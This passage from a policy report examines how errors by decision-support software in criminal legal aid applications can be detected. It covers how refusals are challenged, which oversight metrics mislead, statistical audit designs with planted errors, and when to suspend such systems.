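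The means test is most like the Michigan cases. In both, caseworkers compare an income figure with records, and they won't discover that a rule is wrong by applying it correctly. The 44% figure doesn't apply to the means test, because Michigan's investigators were looking for fraud, while an English caseworker is working out whether someone can pay for a lawyer.

The hiring and lending experiments are closer to the interests of justice test, since participants had to judge people on incomplete information. But those people were fictional, and the participants had no backlog of cases and no solicitor who might complain. Real consequences could make caseworkers more careful, though in the Polish job centres fear of a supervisor made staff less willing to intervene.

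Experiments also tend to contain far more mistakes than a working system would. The doctors in Pakistan met errors in three of six cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading applications is a different task, but if the same thing happens there, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors in a test with many planted errors than they will at work.

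This could favour checking only refusals. In the invented example, 4% of all 10,000 recommendations are wrong, but 60% of the recommended refusals are, so a caseworker who sees only refusals would have good reason to keep looking for mistakes. If the developers improved the software until it wrongly recommended refusing 10 people instead of 300, about one in 21 of her files would contain a mistake, and she might well stop expecting them.

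A further difficulty applies only to the interests of justice test. To count a recommendation as wrong, someone must know the right answer, and two competent officials can disagree about whether a man with an interpreter could question his accuser. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this problem for enforcing the AI Act, since automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. When a caseworker agrees with a recommended refusal in such a case, her decision doesn't show whether she deferred to the software or reached the same view herself.

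## How wrong decisions come to light

A wrong refusal looks the same in the file as a correct one. It comes to light if the applicant challenges it or the authority checks its own decisions for mistakes. Otherwise, the case goes on without a defence lawyer, and the records show that the applicant did not qualify.

### Routes for challenging a refusal

| Refusal | First challenge | Next step | Time limits |
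|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, interests of justice | Review by the Legal Aid Agency | Appeal to the court | Target of two working days for the review; the appeal depends on the court's list |
| England and Wales, means | Correction, new application or hardship review | No appeal; only judicial review | 28 days to report omitted facts or a change; 21 days for a Crown Court eligibility review |
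| Netherlands | Objection to the Legal Aid Board | District court, then Council of State | Six weeks for each step |
| Ireland, District Court | No appeal | Judicial review in the High Court | Three months |

In England and Wales, a person who fails the interests of justice test can ask the Legal Aid Agency in writing for a review. If the agency refuses again, the applicant can appeal to the court. Under the agency's manual, staff should complete 90% of reviews within two working days, but an appeal has to wait for a place in the court's list.

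An applicant who fails the means test can't appeal to the court, but he can point out a mistake, report a change in his finances or ask for a hardship review. If the agency made the mistake, it backdates the grant to the original application. If he forgot to mention his childcare costs, the agency backdates the grant only if he tells it within 28 days. In the Crown Court, someone refused because of a disposable income of £37,500 or more has 21 days to request an eligibility review and send the evidence.

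Dutch applicants use the ordinary procedure for disputing official decisions, under the General Administrative Law Act. They have six weeks to object to the Board. Once that period ends, the Board normally has another six weeks to decide, or twelve if it uses an advisory committee. In urgent cases, a judge can order a temporary measure while the objection is pending. The EU legal aid directive requires an effective remedy, and for someone due in court next week, only the temporary measure could be fast enough.

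Ireland's 1962 Act makes the District Court's decision on legal aid final. The High Court can review whether the judge acted lawfully and fairly, but it doesn't decide the application afresh. In *State (Healy) v Donoghue* (1976), the Supreme Court gave defendants some protection by holding that a person who faces a serious charge and needs a lawyer because they lack education must have the chance to get one at public expense, even if they haven't applied. The ban on appeals would be harder to defend if the judge relied on an income figure produced by software at the Irish Legal Aid Board, since no court would check the figure again.

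It is hard to find out how often challenges succeed. The Legal Aid Agency's annual report on the Director's decisions describes the right to a review but doesn't give the number of reviews or appeals, or their outcomes. The agency also doesn't count complaints about the Director's decisions separately, although many complaints concern the application process or the calculation of criminal contributions. In the Netherlands, the Raad voor Rechtsbijstand (2026) sent its annual report and figures for 2025 to the Senate in April. A total for objections would be a poor measure of challenges by refused defendants unless the Board counted these separately from objections by lawyers, who use the same procedure to dispute their fees.

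### Contesting a refusal without a lawyer

A refused applicant has to show that he can't argue legal points, and doing so requires a legal argument. The man accused of assault would have to explain in writing, in English, why he couldn't question two witnesses through an interpreter. If he explained it well, an official might conclude that he could manage the trial without a lawyer.

He may not have time to use every step. Suppose the agency refuses him on a Monday and his trial is on Friday. A friend reads him the notice on Tuesday, and he asks for a review that day. If the agency meets its target and refuses him again on Thursday, the court has one day to hear his appeal. He could ask for a postponement if he knew that this was possible. If he pleads guilty on Friday, he may see no reason to continue with the appeal.

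A solicitor may help the applicant, but for little money. Under the manual, a solicitor whose client fails the interests of justice test can claim for work up to the value of one hour's preparation. If the client fails the means test before the first hearing and doesn't hire the solicitor privately, the fee for going through the form is £22.81 plus VAT. The solicitor may be paid for the earlier work if a challenge succeeds, which gives some incentive to take on a strong case. Applicants whose claims are valid but look doubtful are probably the least likely to find a solicitor.

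Some people will ask a chatbot instead. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the British research charity the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) warns that general-purpose models often get UK law wrong or apply another country's law. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports the review's findings on more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people asked a legal tool built on GPT-4. In 70% of the questions, the person gave no facts about their situation. Newer models may ask for the missing facts, but an applicant still has to know which facts matter to the test.

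### Finding out that software was involved

An applicant who knows that a program matched his name with a tax record can ask whether it found the right person. If he doesn't know, he may assume that an official checked. Mia Leslie of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, writes in *Counsel* magazine that British authorities' decision letters do not mention automation.

She suggests several ways for lawyers to detect it. Staff guidance may refer to "decision support", or to cases being "flagged" without mentioning who flags them. An authority may issue more decisions than its staff could plausibly have made in the time. A data protection or equality impact assessment may describe the system, but authorities don't generally have to publish these documents. Lawyers can request them under freedom of information law, but may get a refusal or a heavily redacted copy.

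A lawyer can also request the client's own data and ask whether a tool informed the decision. But the client must already suspect something, and the answer covers only that client's case. An authority normally has a month to reply to such a request, and 20 working days for a freedom of information request. Both are too slow for a defendant whose trial is days away. The legal rights to an explanation discussed earlier also depend on the client suspecting something, since people seldom use a right when they don't know that it applies to them.

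The Public Law Project keeps a public register of the tools it has found. This helps lawyers who bring test cases, and a successful test case can help many applicants. An individual defendant would benefit more from a line in the refusal letter saying which records the software used and what income it found.

### Why few appeals prove little

The Legal Aid Agency received 191,778 applications for the magistrates' courts in 2024–25 and granted 97%, which leaves roughly 5,750 that it did not grant. Suppose 115 of those applicants successfully challenged the decision, or 2%. Here are two ways this could happen:

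- The agency wrongly refused 115 people, and all of them challenged the decision.
- The agency wrongly refused 1,150 people, and one in ten of them challenged the decision.

The number of successful challenges is the same in both cases, but in the second case 1,035 people went without a lawyer they were entitled to. The agency can tell these cases apart only by examining refusals that nobody challenged and counting how many were wrong.

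The success rate of appeals is no better a measure of accuracy. If 60% of appeals succeed, officials may be making many mistakes, or solicitors may be appealing only in the strongest cases. If 10% succeed, the original decisions may be good, or the reviewers may be relying on the same wrong income figure as the first caseworker. Successful appeals can still help to find the causes of errors. For example, ten successful appeals over swapped dates of birth would point to a fault in the matching.

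### What authorities measure and publish

Sargeant, a researcher at Cambridge, identified 45 AI tools being used or prepared for use in or around the UK justice system. Only seven had a publicly available evaluation, and one more evaluation was under way. Of the 27 tools in use, 22 had no publicly available evaluation. Governments carried out three of the seven available evaluations, all of their own tools, academics carried out three, and a supplier commissioned one.

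Her central finding is that evaluations "have not yet measured the outcomes that matter most" to the people the system serves. They mostly measure speed, performance on narrow tasks and staff satisfaction. She found no UK study of what happened to people after an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases. She also found no evaluation that tested whether human oversight of a deployed UK tool works.

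The developers say that a person reviews the output of 17 of the 45 tools and that no one reviews the output of ten. For the other 18, it is unclear. These statements describe how the tools were designed, so even for the 17 we know little about what reviewers do. When the Home Office piloted an AI tool that summarises asylum cases, it asked staff whether they relied on the tool too much. None of those interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people who miss an error because of a summary usually don't know it, so interviews can't show whether staff relied on the tool too much.

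The review covers administrative, civil and family justice and includes only a few criminal tools, but Sargeant expects the same problems in criminal justice. Some organisations may also have evaluated their tools without publishing the results. The agency's published figures on criminal legal aid in England and Wales fit the pattern she describes. They show how many applications it granted and how quickly, but not how many refusals were wrong.

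The Dutch Board publishes more about how its software works, but its sample check covers only grants.

### What each measure can hide

An authority that wants to know more will probably start with figures its systems already record.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often staff change a recommendation | Mistakes they accept, and good recommendations they overturn |
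| Agreement rate | How often staff and software reach the same result | Whether staff decided independently, and whether both were wrong |
| Appeal success | Mistakes among the decisions people challenged | Mistakes that nobody challenged |
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | What the reviewer did with the time |
| Wrong refusals and wrong grants by group | Who bears the mistakes | Differences in small groups, and people who never applied |

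A low *override rate* can come from a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a careful caseworker corrects all 20, for an override rate of 2%. If the software gets 200 wrong and an inattentive caseworker corrects only 20, the rate is still 2%, but 180 mistakes remain. The Polish job centres reported an even lower rate. A sudden change in the rate is more informative, because it may follow a software update or a new caseload target.

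A high rate of agreement between officials and a program can also be misleading when nearly all applications succeed. If an official and a program each granted 97% of applications at random, they would agree on about 94% of all applications, but on only 1.5% of those that at least one of them refused. An authority should therefore publish the rate of agreement on refusals separately, based on decisions that officials made before they saw the program's output.

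*Time per case* is most useful as a warning that files aren't being checked properly, because nobody can check three payslips and a tenancy agreement in 40 seconds. A file that stays open for 20 minutes may have been read carefully, or the reviewer may have been doing something else. Time saved is also a poor measure of success. Sargeant reports that civil servants in the UK's business and trade department said an AI assistant saved them time, but the department's evaluation found no evidence that its productivity improved.

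Results by group can reveal mistakes that an average hides. Sargeant describes an Australian study of a tool that sends requests for free legal help to the right legal team. Its overall F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, was 0.67, but for older people it was 0.54. In employment matters, one of its best categories, it scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people. In criminal law, it scored 0.65 overall and 0.57 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander users. The tool only directed requests, but a model that reads legal aid applications could have the same fault.

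To report wrong refusals by group, the authority has to know which refusals were wrong, and it cannot learn this from any of the figures its systems record automatically.

### Deciding a sample again

The most direct test is to have experienced people decide a random sample of refusals again, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. They should do this before the notices go out, so that the authority can correct any mistake in time. They also need some granted files mixed in, or they will know that every file is a refusal.

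The sample must come mainly from refusals. If an agency that grants 97% of applications picked 300 at random, it would get about nine refusals. Even if reviewers found no mistakes in those nine, the error rate among refusals could still be as high as 28%.

Suppose the agency samples 300 refusals and finds no mistake. If the true rate of wrong refusals were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

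(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Even if a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 1%, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the sample size. At that rate, about 57 people would be wrongly refused among 5,750 refusals a year. One mistake in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The result is much less certain for small groups. If 15 of the 300 applicants used an interpreter and none of their refusals was wrong, the true rate of wrong refusals among interpreter users could still be as high as 18%. The authority should sample more of their files, then correct for the extra files when it calculates the overall rate.

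Two people should decide each interests-of-justice file independently, because competent officials can disagree. If they disagree on 8% of the files and the software disagrees with one of them on another 8%, that isn't clear evidence that the software performs worse than an official. A panel that includes a defence lawyer could settle the disputed cases, and the authority should publish how many there were.

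For part of the sample, the auditors should phone the solicitor or the applicant, with an independent interpreter where needed, and compare the answers with the file. Rereading the file won't reveal that an answer was mistranslated or that the recorded salary belongs to someone else. Phoning costs more, but it may be the only check that finds errors made before the decision stage.

### Planting known errors

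After launch, the authority can keep testing caseworkers by mixing files with planted errors into their normal work. The files should be invented, or copied from closed cases with the personal details changed, so that no real applicant is delayed or wrongly refused. Caseworkers should know that such tests take place, but not which files are tests.

Suppose caseworkers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. With only 50 errors, luck plays a large part. A common way to allow for it is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

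[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 56% to 81%. Of the 300 people the software wrongly recommended refusing in the earlier invented example, 57 would still be refused at a detection rate of 81%, and 132 at 56%. The authority would need about 320 planted errors to narrow the range to five points either side of 70%. If a few caseworkers handled most of the test files, the real uncertainty would be larger, because one person's habits would affect many results.

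The average can also hide a kind of error that caseworkers usually miss. Caseworkers might catch all ten outdated salaries, nine of ten wrong totals, eight of ten one-off overtime payments, six of ten missing illnesses and two of ten mistranslations. They would have caught 35 of the 50 errors, but an applicant whose statement the software mistranslated would have little protection. The authority should therefore report the rate for each kind of error. It should also count the correct recommendations that caseworkers overturned, because otherwise a caseworker who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

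Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This makes the test slow. With one planted error in every 100 files, caseworkers would have to handle 5,000 files to encounter 50 planted errors.

### Comparing staff with and without the tool

The authority can test whether applicants would be better off without the software, which a detection rate doesn't show, by repeating the earlier pre-launch comparison with real applications. It randomly assigns these to caseworkers with or without the software's recommendation, then has auditors decide the refusals again without knowing which group each file came from.

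Suppose staff wrongly refuse 0.5% of all applicants without the tool and 1% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the authority would need about 4,700 applications in each group. The English magistrates' courts produce that many in under three weeks. If 3% end in refusal, auditors could count the wrong refusals by re-deciding only about 280 files across both groups. They would also need to check a sample of the grants, since a tool that recommended granting everything would produce no wrong refusals.

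Such trials are possible in legal services. Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, tested an assistant called Caddy by randomly sending advisers' questions either to the tool or to a supervisor. According to Sargeant, the published results cover advisers' experience but not clients', and the full evaluation has not appeared. A legal aid trial should record whether the applicant had a lawyer at the first hearing, how long the decision took and whether the case was postponed.

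A trial of this kind is difficult to justify if the authority already suspects that the tool causes wrong refusals. The authority should first test the tool on closed cases, then let it make recommendations that nobody acts on, and start the live trial only if those recommendations are good enough.

### Auditing refusals, grants and missing applications

An audit of grants protects public money and can also find excessive contributions, but a late check can leave a defendant without a lawyer in the middle of a case. Under the English manual, if the agency finds that it granted aid in the magistrates' court by mistake, it withdraws the grant from the date it discovers the error, and the client must pay for any further work. In the Crown Court, the agency instead recalculates the contribution and lets the defendant choose whether to keep the lawyer on those terms. An authority that tests software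 on real applicants could promise to leave mistaken grants in place until the case ends, unless the applicant lied.

Auditors should also look for people who never got as far as a decision. They could ask a sample of unrepresented defendants at court whether they applied for legal aid and, if not, why not.

Testing needs to be repeated. Sargeant points out that suppliers update models often, sometimes with little notice, and that a new version can improve on some tasks and get worse on others. Staff also change how they use the output as they learn to trust or distrust it. It would be reasonable to repeat the planted errors and the audit of refusals every quarter, and to test each new version on closed cases before staff see its recommendations. In the policy brief accompanying her review, Sargeant recommends testing human oversight as a real safeguard and paying attention to the conditions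 under which it fails.

### When to suspend a system

From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that its use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no number of wrong refusals, so a legal aid authority would have to choose its own limits, preferably before launch and in public. These would be reasonable ones:

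| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A fault that could recur has caused a wrong refusal | Stop recommending refusals at once |
| The upper bound for wrong refusals is above the agreed limit | Suspend recommended refusals until a larger sample shows that the rate is acceptable |
| Staff wrongly refuse more people with the tool than without it | Withdraw the recommendations |
| The lower end of the range for the detection rate is below what the authority assumed at launch | Suspend recommended refusals |
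| One group has clearly more wrong refusals than others | Send that group's applications to staff without a recommendation, and suspend the tool if nobody can find the cause |
| The authority has lost the records or skipped the audit | Suspend until it can test the system again |

Using the upper bound protects applicants from the risk of a small sample. Suppose at most 2% of refusals may be wrong, and an audit finds three wrong ones among 300. The observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%, so the system fails.

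This rule can also suspend a system whose true error rate is within the limit. With 300 files and a 2% limit, a system passes only if the auditors find no more than one mistake. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass about one time in five. With 1,000 files, the auditors could find up to 12 mistakes and the system would still pass, so the same system would pass about four times in five. An authority that wants fewer false alarms should pay for a larger sample instead of raising the limit. At 15 minutes per file and two readers, 1,000 files take 500 hours, or €20,000 at the €40 an hour assumed earlier.

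Automatic approvals can usually continue during a suspension, unless the fault sets contributions too high. The authority needs enough trained caseworkers to take over the refused files. If it has cut those posts, switching off the software creates a queue, so managers will be reluctant to do it. For the same reason, the manager responsible for processing targets shouldn't be the person who orders a suspension.

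After stopping the software, the authority has to find the people the software has already harmed. It should search its records for every refusal with the same fault and decide those applications again, starting with defendants who have a hearing soon. If a case has ended, the authority should write to the defendant and the court to say that the refusal was wrong, and pay for a lawyer to advise on an appeal. Some defendants will be in prison, so the address on their application will be out of date.
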